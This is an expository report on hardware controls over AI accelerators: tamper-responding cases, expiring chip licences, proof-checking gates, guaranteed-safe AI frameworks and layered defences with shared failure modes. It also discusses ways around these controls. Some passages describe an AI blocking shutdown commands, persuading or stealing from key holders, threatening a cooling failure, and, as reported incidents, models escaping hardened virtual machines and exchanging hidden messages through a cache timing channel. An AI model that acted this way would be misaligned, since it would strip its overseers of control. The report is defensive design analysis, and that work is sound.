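Damage to a device's case is easier to detect if the case works as a physically unclonable function, a material whose tiny irregularities serve as a secret number. The device measures the electrical properties of a conducting mesh in the case's walls and derives its signing key from them. Cutting the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer sign reports. This design needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

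### Cases that destroy what they protect

Tamper-responding hardware has to detect an intrusion as it happens. Some sensors monitor a mesh in the walls of the case or the way radio waves travel inside it. Others detect lasers, radiation, and unusual changes in voltage or temperature. A battery keeps the sensors running if someone cuts the power.

Erasing the keys protects secrets and prevents false reports, but it may leave a working accelerator, and a state openly breaking a treaty needs nothing more. Petrie and Aarne therefore describe ways to disable the chip permanently. Charged capacitors, which could be added to existing designs, could send a destructive voltage through it. A manufacturer could also build in thousands of tiny switches that connect permanently when the alarm goes off, making the chip useless. They also mention a more experimental option, igniting a thin layer of reactive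 material on the chip.

The chip can instead depend on a secret that it erases, which is gentler but weaker. For instance, it might need its key to decrypt firmware it cannot run without. If one employee of the manufacturer leaked that firmware, a state could use it to revive all of the chips it holds.

### The record of sealed devices

Banks have used sealed devices for decades to protect the keys behind card payments and cash machines. The American standard FIPS 140-3 grades such security modules from 1 to 4. At level 4, a device has to detect physical intrusion from any direction and erase its secrets. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with this grade, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them.

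An older IBM module, the 4758, also had the highest grade for its hardware. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted banking keys from it without opening the case, using about 20 minutes of access, a $995 circuit board and two days of computing. The flaw was in the banking software, and IBM repaired it with an update. A flexHEG could fail in the same way if an AI found a mistake in the guarantee processor's program.

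Cheaper devices have done worse. In 2008 another Cambridge team showed that criminals could use simple equipment to record card details and PINs from two payment terminals widely used in Britain. Both terminals had passed security evaluations, but their tamper sensors didn't protect the wiring that carried this data.

Like seals for nuclear treaties, a flexHEG would have to withstand a state with time and skilled staff. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, citing research by Roger Johnston and his colleagues. They argue that an owner would struggle to break the seals on a large share of a data centre unnoticed, especially if cameras also monitor the machines. That difficulty gives less protection against someone who needs only eight accelerators to run a stolen model than against someone who needs 700.

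These records come from devices that are smaller and cooler than an AI accelerator and usually contain less valuable secrets. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but find it difficult to estimate the cost for each additional device. The owner in the example could spend $143,000 per chip on cheating, and no public figure shows whether defeating a good enclosure would cost more. To find out, a designer would have to pay an independent laboratory to try to defeat one.

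### Licences that run out

An owner or an AI can defeat an off-switch that waits for a command by blocking the command. An expiring licence avoids this. The guarantee processor lets the accelerator run only while it has a valid licence, which is a signed message with an expiry date or a limit on the amount of work. If nobody renews the licence, the accelerator stops. An AI that controls the whole data centre cannot forge a renewal without the signing key, but it can try to persuade the people who hold the key.

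The chip doesn't need an internet connection to receive its licence. Someone can deliver the licence on a memory stick or through a one-way inward link, so no data have to leave the building. The licence can also require the latest version of the rules, which stops an owner from ignoring updates.

The length of the licence determines how much computing an owner can do after breaking an agreement. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example interval for updates. In 90 days, the 70,000 accelerators can perform about 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, enough for two forbidden training runs, while in a week they can complete only a sixth of one. Weekly licences are therefore safer, but a week's delay at the issuing office could stop the data centre.

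The chip also needs a clock that the owner cannot turn back. A counter of operating cycles is simpler, but an owner could leave chips idle and save their permitted use for later. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring reports of use to prevent this.

### Foster's licensing proposal

Congressman Bill Foster has argued for such licences since at least 2025. Reuters reported that he planned a bill that year to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence under export controls. In a talk that May, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), Foster also proposed time-limited licences and international cooperation on licensing accelerators. Infobae reports that he plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require every advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting.

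His party won at least 259 seats and will control the House of Representatives from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That improves the proposal's chances, but other lawmakers have been more cautious about shutting chips down. A draft of the Chip Security Act did not require kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A licensing law would have to specify how a customer can appeal and whether the chips keep running during the appeal.

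### What exists and how long the rest would take

Many of the parts already exist. Banks buy sealed security modules, network cards encrypt data at high speed, and OpenTitan and Caliptra provide open designs for a root of trust. Petrie and Aarne also mention a flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use, and a case monitored by radio waves, though the published tests of the case used only metal probes. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have publicly tested a complete flexHEG on a leading accelerator.

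Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Their plan would take roughly 40 to 90 person-years of specialist work, which several teams could share. If the parts fit existing equipment easily, deployment could begin within two to four years.

| Where the check is | Time | Chips already sold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
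| Built into the accelerator | 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in frontier development | Cannot have it | The delay |
| Added card and sealed case | 2 to 4 years if it fits easily | Can have it if the owner cooperates | Easier to separate from the accelerator |
| New firmware | 2 to 4 years if it fits easily | Can have it if the maker signs it and the owner installs it | Physical attacks on the start-up check |
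| Software in a trusted execution environment | Soonest | Can have it if the hardware supports it | The owner can run other software |

The longer estimate for built-in hardware is one to four years to change the chip designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for developing the most advanced models. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the new chips would take over between late 2030 and late 2034.

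Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally accept a cost increase of 1% to 2%, and 5% if a regulation required it. For the $2.5 billion of hardware in the example, that is $25 million to $50 million normally, or $125 million under a regulation. The lower range works out to $360 to $710 per accelerator, which would have to cover the case, the sensors, the interlock and the guarantee processor.

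Chips already sold leave a lasting gap in these controls. A cooperative owner can put them in sealed racks, but nobody can make a smuggler install new firmware. As models improve, smuggled chips will become less useful for training the best ones, but they can still run stolen or published models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), which supports flexHEG, counts this older hardware among the main problems of the transition.

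### Hidden flaws from the factory

A sealed case is no help if someone builds a weakness into it. Petrie and Aarne consider this problem especially difficult under a treaty, because the states being checked may take part in designing and making the hardware. A state could, for example, favour a case it knows how to open with a certain laser.

One defence would be to scan finished chips and compare them with a published design, if researchers find a reliable way to do it. Inspectors would need only one scan to find a hidden circuit that the factory adds to every chip, but thousands of scans if the factory alters only one chip in a thousand.

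A second defence is to put three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each device and follow the majority, so that one dishonest manufacturer can't approve a forbidden program alone. If the device instead stopped whenever the three disagreed, that manufacturer could shut it down. The processors could also be programmable chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. A factory would have more trouble sabotaging a function without knowing where on the chip it will be.

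### Accidental shutdowns

If each case had a false alarm once in a hundred years on average, 70,000 cases would have about 700 a year, or two a day. If every alarm destroyed an accelerator worth $36,000, the owner would lose $25 million a year. That may be affordable, but a fault that affects many cases at once would not be. Since some sensors react to heat, a cooling failure could destroy a whole hall of accelerators. An AI that controlled the cooling could threaten to cause such a failure.

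A designer can reduce the risk of a false alarm by requiring signs of tampering from several sensors, but that gives an intruder more chances to stay below the threshold. For domestic rules, it is usually enough to erase the keys and have the manufacturer examine the device before issuing new ones. Permanent destruction makes sense mainly against a state that might openly break a treaty. In either case, the AI should not control the cooling.

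### Fear of back doors

In July 2025, China's regulator questioned Nvidia about back doors in its H20 chip, including whether the chip could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia replied that building in back doors or kill switches would help hackers. This is a good argument against a secret command that can stop any chip, because anyone who stole the command could use it against hospitals, banks or an army.

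Petrie and colleagues separate the tamper response from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. They also want the whole flexHEG design to be open to inspection. If licences arrive through a one-way link, that link cannot carry secrets out of the building. These measures address much of the fear of spying and hidden commands, but owners could still fear a shutdown, because a chip that needs regular licences has an off-switch by design and its owner depends on whoever issues them.

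### Who holds the keys

If the US government alone signed the licences, it could stop every such chip in the world by letting them expire, or demand political concessions in return for renewing them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that governments could use such controls for surveillance or to suppress legitimate activities. Gomes cites findings that only 30 countries have public cloud regions with AI accelerators and that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in large clusters. Most countries would therefore be subject to rules made elsewhere. He proposes an international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

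Petrie and Aarne would require signatures from several parties. If changing the rules takes three of five states, no single state can impose its own. But if renewals also need three signatures, any three states can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Requiring four signatures for both makes it harder to impose new rules but lets any two states block renewals. The thresholds can differ, for example four signatures for a new rule and two for a routine renewal. But then two allies could keep each other's chips running after breaking the agreement, and an AI would need to get only two keys, by theft or persuasion.

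The chips could also have a minimum level of service that nobody can revoke, such as running at reduced speed without a licence. This would protect hospitals and other ordinary users from blackmail, but it would leave a rogue AI or a treaty-breaking state with some computing power. If the permanent rules contained a flaw, nobody could repair it without the owners' consent. The minimum must therefore be too low for a dangerous training run but high enough that customers will buy the chips.

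## Allowing actions only with a proof or a signature

An expiring licence lets outsiders decide whether a chip runs, but doesn't let them control each action it takes. Tegmark and Omohundro propose checking every dangerous action before it happens. A drone, an accelerator or a machine that makes DNA would carry out a command only if the command came with a mathematical proof that it obeys the device's rules. An AI could write the proof without anyone having to trust that AI.

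### Hard to find, easy to check

For a computer, a proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A checker reads the list once, but a prover has to find it among candidates whose number grows exponentially with the proof's length. If every line offers two choices, a 40-line proof has about 1.1 trillion candidates. A prover that guesses a useful halfway result only has to search for two 20-line proofs, with about 2.1 million candidates between them. Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to become good at such guesses because human programmers already work this way, splitting a large program into parts and having a reason why each part is correct.

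A proof checker can be short enough for a specialist to study completely. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a 300-line checker that can check any proof in standard set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let an AI write programs and proofs, but never the checker. A false proof can then get through only if the checker has a flaw, however intelligent the AI is.

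### Code, hardware and contracts

The computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a proof that it will meet a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Early uses proved modest properties, such as that a program never mixes up different types of data. Tegmark and Omohundro think AI can extend the method to far more complicated rules.

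A device is provably compliant if it cannot act against its specification. Before each action, secure hardware checks a set of conditions called a provable contract. The contract can require a proof, a signature, a zero-knowledge proof or a combination. Another contract can set how people change the rules, for example by a vote.

In Tegmark and Omohundro's example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. If every device had a contract, the accelerators would not run an uncertified design program, the DNA machine would not make the DNA and the drones would not fly. The two researchers would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then accelerators and the factories that make them.

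They expect the programs that finally run to be ordinary code, because neural networks look too messy to prove much about. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other tools would translate these into code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add. An automated tool turned its method into a short program, and the verification language Dafny proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and addition is very far from what a large language model does.

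Another gap in the plan is that accelerators accepting only proved programs cannot run the unproved networks that are supposed to discover the methods. A specification could allow training as long as the training program has no outside connection, but safety during training would then depend on isolation again.

### A drone that stays inside its fence

Suppose an AI writes the control program for a drone that must not cross a fence. The drone speeds up and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so at a speed of *v* metres per second it needs *v*<sup>2</sup>/10 metres to stop, or 40 metres at 20 metres per second. Every tenth of a second, the program makes the drone either speed up or brake. It makes the drone speed up only if the drone would still have room to stop a tenth of a second later.

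Nobody can test every possible flight, but a short proof covers them all:

- At the start, the drone is standing still inside the fence, so it has room to stop.
- If it has room to stop now, it will also have room a tenth of a second later. If it speeds up, the program has already calculated this. If it brakes, its stopping distance shrinks by exactly the distance it travels.
- A drone that always has room to stop never crosses the fence.

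For example, when the drone is 43 metres from the fence and flying at 20 metres per second, speeding up would leave it 41 metres from the fence and needing 42 metres to stop, so the program brakes. The drone stores the specification and the checker, and the AI supplies the program and the proof. If the proof contains a mistake, the drone stays on the ground.

The proof assumes that the brakes work as described. If a tailwind reduces braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and may cross the fence by 10 metres. A designer can assume weaker brakes, but this makes the drone slower. The drone's position reading also has to be correct, and it won't be if someone sends the drone a false satellite signal. The rule covers only the fence, so it doesn't prevent the drone from hitting somebody inside it.

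### When a signature is enough

A device can check some simple rules without a proof. For example, a DNA synthesizer can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences. A proof becomes useful when the device has to accept a whole program, because the program may run in more situations than anyone could check one by one.

When a rule is too vague to write down, the device can require people's signatures instead. A DNA machine might make an unfamiliar sequence only after two biologists have signed that exact order. The signatures prevent an AI from forging an approval or changing the order afterwards, but not from misleading the biologists. People have to judge well every time they sign, whereas a proof requires them to get the specification right only once, and they can take months over it.

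Requiring a proof or a signature helps only if the rule it enforces is a good one. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000". Even a perfect proof that the missiles would launch only with the correct code would have provided little security, because the code was so easy to guess.

### A gate that corrects commands

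Governable AI, a design by Wang and colleagues, places a small computer, the controller, between the AI and the equipment. In a car, only the controller connects to the sensors, steering, motor and brakes. The AI sends it commands without proofs, and a program called the rule enforcement module checks each command against the rules and the state of the car. If the AI asks for a sharper turn than is safe at the current speed, the module substitutes the sharpest safe turn. It can also reject a command and let the AI try again.

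The rules use a restricted language without recursion or probabilities, so the same command in the same situation always gets the same answer. Transport experts could write them without programming. A responsible authority then signs the rules on an offline computer, using a key that never leaves a small cryptographic device. The module loads only signed rules, and the controller can require several signatures for important changes.

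Wang and colleagues give a formal proof that no command from the AI can make the car do something unacceptable. They assume that the rules are adequate and that the module applies them correctly. From these assumptions and the properties of signatures, they derive that the genuine module runs with the genuine rules. The logic is valid, but they assume most of what a sceptic would want to see proved.

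The operating system is a particular weakness because an AI can exploit a flaw in it after it has started, much as OpenAI's models did when they escaped from hardened virtual machines. Wang and colleagues consider an attack on the operating system blocked because a security chip checks its signature when the controller starts, but a genuine operating system can still have flaws. The prototype runs on Linux, whose core has more than 30 million lines of code, far too many to meet Anderson's condition that people can analyse a reference monitor completely. The architecture would be much more convincing on a smaller operating system.

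In the experiments, a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, planned routes on ten random maps of each size. Without the module, it succeeded on 90% of the 3 by 3 maps, 70% of the 5 by 5 maps and 10% of the 7 by 7 maps. With the module rejecting moves off the road, it always succeeded. The controller also did not load altered rules or an altered module, and it stopped another program from reaching the controls. None of these tests involved a capable AI searching for flaws in Linux, so they test less than the paper claims.

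### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general framework, in which a safety guarantee has three parts. The world model describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. In the drone example, the world model includes the drone's braking power and the position of the fence, and the specification is that the drone never crosses the fence.

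Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. The table gives examples from their scales.

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Most ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Models proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Specification | Ordinary language that another AI interprets | Hand-written rules for a few properties | Everything people might want, in every situation |
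| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated searches for failures | A proof short enough for people to read |

The guarantee can be probabilistic. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If an AI acts once per second and the chance of an error is one in a million at each step, the guarantee is 92% for a day but only about 7% for 30 days. The 7% is a lower bound on the chance of staying safe, so it doesn't mean that an accident is likely. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited time, watching for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a simple backup controller, since switching off a self-driving car's controls at full speed, for example, would be dangerous.

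People are hard to predict, so the world model can list everything they might do, and the proof must then hold in every case. This is safe but restrictive. A delivery robot that must allow for every step a pedestrian could take may never get through a crowd.

Dalrymple worked on these ideas at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop them. The programme's central idea was a gatekeeper, an AI system that uses proofs to check what other AI systems propose to do in a particular field.

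### What people and AI have proved

seL4, the core of an operating system, is the best-known verified program that resembles what a gatekeeper would be built on. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what its specification describes, which rules out whole classes of common programming errors. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code, and took about 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying 30 million lines of Linux would take about 70,000 person-years.

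Proofs on that scale are feasible only if AI does most of the proving. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and a Meta system 82.6% in 2022. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. They succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Most of these tasks were much smaller than an operating system.

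AI has advanced much further in mathematics. The VP ≠ VNP proofs of November 2026 support Tegmark and Omohundro's main prediction, that machines would learn to find proofs that people cannot. They are weaker evidence about software, where somebody must first write a specification and the proof must then cover thousands of dull details.

Writing specifications may become the bottleneck, and so may checking them. People had not yet checked the specifications for Anthropic's lattice papers. If an AI writes the program, the proof and the specification, people know that the program meets the specification, but they don't know whether the specification describes what they wanted.

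### Faults around the proved part

The 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler, which translates the code for the processor, made no mistakes. It also assumed that the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. For some processors, researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler by checking the translated program. Further proofs show that seL4 can keep programs from reading each other's data, but they don't cover timing channels, such as the cache through which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages.

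Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware, and cite research on Rowhammer. A proof about a program assumes that a stored bit changes only when the program changes it. Rowhammer flips bits without the program writing to them, so the theorem, though still true, no longer describes the machine.

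Verified systems can still contain ordinary mistakes. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for running a service on several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs came from the specifications, the verification tools and the unproved code that connected the systems to the network and the disk. The proofs had still ruled out many possible errors, but an attacker would concentrate on the parts they didn't cover.

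Proof checkers have bugs too. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, a widely used checker that is much more complex than Metamath's. Mathematicians rarely hit such a bug by accident, but an AI trying to get a false proof accepted would look for one. Even a 300-line checker depends on the programming language, operating system and processor that run it. The designer of a dangerous device should use a small checker on simple hardware, and preferably require several checkers written by different people to all accept the proof.

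### Harm that nobody can specify

Better checkers would not answer the main objection, which is that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Andrew Dickson develops this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Engineers formally verified software for landing the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they showed only that the program would not fail because of its own bugs. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

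Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that to predict precisely what a new virus does to people, a computer would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single, unusually simple cell, while a body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. Google's map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1,400 terabytes, so a map of the whole brain would need about 1.4 billion terabytes.

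Social harm may have no definition. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone shows it in the wrong context, and an AI that supplies the photograph cannot know where it will end up. Similarly, proving that a program resists attack is much easier than proving that it never harms other people's programs. The second proof would need a specification that covers every way a harmless-looking message might trigger an unknown flaw in someone else's computer.

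A reply published with Dickson's essay argues that he attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make, because proving that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make certain pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. Dalrymple and colleagues do propose such machines, but their paper also describes an AI that checks whether the risk of a given sequence being used harmfully stays below a set bound. Dickson's objection is a fair criticism of the second proposal but mostly doesn't apply to the first.

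Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down. But if biologists know little about how a sequence affects people, a model that accurately represents their uncertainty will give a bound too weak to be useful.

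Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible. He points out that a proof based on today's physics may become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. That danger seems small for a drone or a DNA machine, since new theories rarely change predictions about ordinary objects. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more serious limit: even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic without detailed facts about human cells.

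Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports ongoing work showing that even simplified forms of an AI checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This matters less for a gate that requires proofs, because the AI has to search for the proof and the gate can refuse any action that comes without one. However, the gate may refuse many safe actions because nobody has found proofs for them.

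In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) favors formal verification as one method among several, but thinks many papers substantially overstate what it can do. That criticism applies to Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that proof is the only path to control.

### Devices with and without a gate

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with problems that have a clear specification before trying to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct". Their examples include computers that nobody can access without valid credentials and software that doesn't leak private data. In a direct reply to Dickson, Omohundro agrees that the scarcity of such proofs today is some evidence that they are difficult, but he expects them to take little effort with AI and points out that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify.

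This is a good reply for narrow devices. A designer can prove that a drone's program never takes it across a set boundary, or that a chip stops when its licence expires, provided the hardware behaves as modelled. Such proofs would have prevented many past break-ins that relied on programming errors.

However, a narrow rule can miss the danger that people most want to avoid. A DNA synthesizer that refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens protects well against those pathogens, but it wouldn't block a new virus designed by an AI. The manufacturer could instead allow only sequences that biologists already consider harmless. That would block the new virus, but it would also block much useful research unless people approve exceptions by signature.

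A gate also does nothing about devices that lack one. If 990 of a country's 1,000 DNA machines have perfect gates, an attacker needs only one of the other ten. Gating 99% of devices helps far more when the harm requires many devices at once. If gates keep 99% of accelerators out of a forbidden training run, the rest may be too few and too scattered to complete it. But running a stolen model takes only eight accelerators, and someone will have eight old ones without gates. Omohundro himself expects the risk to be greatest in the years before every AI operates under a single proven infrastructure.

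Gates are more dependable when their purpose is to protect the device itself. A dam that opens its sluices only for signed commands that keep water levels safe is protected from remote attackers, even if other dams have no such check. An AI could buy an unprotected drone, but the drone wouldn't help it forge the dam operators' signatures. The operators still have to keep the wiring behind a locked door, because anyone who can reach the motor directly can run it without a signed command.

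## Combining the layers and finding their shared weaknesses

Most of the other tools leave a gap, just as the dam's gate needs a locked door around its motor, and designers usually respond by adding another layer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's value depends on whether an attacker has to get past it and whether the flaw that defeats it also defeats the other layers.

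### All of them, or only the weakest

Suppose three barriers each have a 5% chance of failing within a year, and they fail independently. If they stand one behind another, like locked doors along a corridor, an intruder gets through only if all three fail. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000. If they are separate outside doors, the intruder needs only one to fail, and the chance is 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 14%, which is over 1,000 times higher. Keeping copies of a model at three well-guarded sites is like having three outside doors, because an intruder can get the model by breaking into any one of them.

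Someone trying to evade an international agreement on AI can also choose among several ways to cheat. Baker and colleagues divide the task of checking such an agreement into four parts, and a cheat will target the one where he is least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors would detect cheating in three of the parts with 95% to 99% probability, but a hidden data centre with only 40%. The agreement as a whole would then have a detection rate of about 40%, and improving the other three parts would not raise it.

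A cheater can also break each rule a little, for instance by doing half of a forbidden training run in a declared data centre and half in a hidden one. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each part at half the overall limit.

Barriers against different threats don't back each other up either. Gomes lists five threats from published models and the hardware, software, institutions and liability laws that could counter them. No single kind of measure covers all five. He lists no software measure against the evasion of export controls, so only three of the four layers apply to smuggling.

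### One cause for several failures

The figure of one in 8,000 is correct only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from one cause that defeats all three, such as a flaw in a chip they all use. That cause occurs with probability 0.005. Each layer also fails for its own reasons with probability 0.045, so all three do so together with probability 0.045<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.00009. The total probability that all three layers fail is then about 0.0051, about 40 times the original figure.

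| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 1 in 8,000 |
| Three layers that share a tenth of their failures | 1 in 196 |
| A fourth layer with the same shared cause | 1 in 200 |
| Instead, a fourth layer that fails half the time but for unrelated reasons | 1 in 393 |
| Three layers that share only a hundredth of their failures | 1 in 1,610 |

A fourth layer of the same kind barely reduces the risk, because the shared cause defeats it too, while a poor but unrelated layer halves it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, reach the same conclusion about methods of training AI to behave well. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same circumstances. They therefore argue that researchers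 should often prefer a method that fails in different circumstances over a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest.

One shared cause they identify is that developers may be unwilling to pay for safety. This also applies to physical and cryptographic layers. A slow line, encrypted memory and random inspections have no technical flaw in common, but they all take time and money, so an owner who is losing to a competitor could relax all three at once.

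### When AI builds, guards and tests

Engineers have long hoped to get independent layers by having different people write the same program separately. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with a program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor, and found that separately written versions failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. Five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, produced 48 versions, which also shared many failures.

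The paper also cites evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. If AI writes a data centre's security software, reviews it and then tries to break it, a kind of mistake that the AI doesn't recognise could get through all three steps. OpenAI uses its own models to search its barriers for flaws. If similar models helped to write the software, that search is weaker evidence that no flaws remain.

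A designer can reduce this dependence by having people write and check the smallest and most important parts, such as a 300-line proof checker. For larger programs, the testers should at least use models from a different developer, although the evidence that different models make similar errors suggests this helps less than one might expect.

### An attacker who looks for the common cause

Probabilities like these work well for accidents. An engineer can rely on counts of how often pumps break down, because the breakdowns aren't deliberately timed for when the backup pump is being repaired. An attacker can pick that moment, and a flaw shared by several layers is the most valuable thing he can find.

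Suppose a designer calculates a 0.5% chance that all the layers fail together. If this means that one attack in 200 succeeds, an AI that can try 1,000 times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If it means a 0.5% chance that a shared flaw exists, repeated attempts matter less, but the figure is only the designer's guess about her own mistakes. No record of past failures can confirm it for a new system facing a more capable attacker.

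Defenders can limit the number of attempts. If guards disconnect the system after the third failed attack, an attacker with a 0.5% chance each time succeeds only about 1.5% of the time. But this doesn't help if the attacker can practise on a copy of the software elsewhere. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the checks so that outsiders can look for flaws, and keeping others secret so that a cheat cannot prepare for all of them.

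A designer can get better evidence by hiring a team, giving it the complete design and paying it for any single method that defeats two layers at once. If the team finds one, the designer learns what to separate. Otherwise, she knows how much effort went into the search.

### What falls together

The table shows what happens to each tool if one thing it may depend on fails. "Operator" means whoever runs the building.

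| Tool | Rests on | Signature algorithm broken | Chip designer dishonest | One key holder dishonest | Operator dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow outgoing line | A simple circuit and a search for other exits | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Encrypted weights, key divided among five officers | AES and a clean machine to combine the shares | Holds | Exposed during use | Holds | Exposed during use |
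| Location by timed signals | The chip's key and a trusted server | Fails | Fails | Fails if he runs the server | Chip can only seem farther away |
| Signed reports from chips | The chip's key and the maker's certificates | Fails | Fails | Fails if he has the maker's key | Fails with today's processors |
| Proofs of computation | A hash function | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds for declared work only |
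| Sealed case with licences | The case, its processor and the issuers' keys | Fails | Fails if he designed the processor | Holds if several must sign | Holds until he defeats the case |
| Gate for actions | Its rules and a small controller | Fails if the rules arrive signed | Fails if he designed the controller | Holds if several must sign | Fails if he can rewire it |
| Random inspections | Inspectors who recognise tampering | Holds | Misses flaws built in at the factory | Holds | Weaker if he knows the dates |

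If timed signals, signed reports, licences and signed rules all use the same signature algorithm, a single mathematical discovery that breaks it defeats all four layers. Adding a slow line or random inspections gives more protection than adding a fifth tool that checks signatures. For each claim, a designer should choose tools that don't all share the same weakness.

Hash functions are another shared cause of failure, since signatures, commitments, proofs and start-up checks all use them. If someone broke SHA-256, most of the cryptography in the table would fail at once. A model's owner can protect its fingerprint by publishing two hashes from functions with different designs, such as SHA-256 and SHA3-256. A forger would then need two files that match under both. The second hash is worth adding because it takes only minutes and the fingerprint has to last for years.

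### Six ways to check an agreement

Baker and colleagues propose the most detailed combination of layers so far. They identify six groups of methods, which they call largely independent, that could each check compliance with an agreement from start to finish. The design is meant for rules governing thousands of chips running for months, so it doesn't necessarily cover a stolen model running on eight accelerators.

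| Layer | What it observes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Programs and data on the chip itself | The supplier may be untrustworthy, and flaws may require new chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Inspectors must work out from the traffic what the chips computed |
| Analog sensors, with sample reruns on secured chips | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Small amounts of secret work fall within the margin of error |
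| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | What employees reveal by accident | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, communications and computer networks | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers can back each other up because they measure different things. A chip with a hidden flaw could send false reports about its work, but a power meter made by someone else would still record the electricity it used. If the owner tampered with the meter as well, he would need more helpers, and any of them might reveal the scheme. One hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chip manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

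A violation is much more likely to be revealed if many people know of it. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one does so is 18% with ten people, 64% with 50, and 99.7% with 287, the number of contributors that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists. But an owner who plans to cheat will pick a few loyal people, whose decisions to stay silent are not independent. Baker and colleagues also expect fewer people to be involved as AI takes over more of the engineering.

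The claim that the six layers are largely independent is somewhat overstated. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and many intelligence operations could all fail against a small, disciplined team. The three technical layers all rely on devices that somebody must inspect for tampering and hidden functions.

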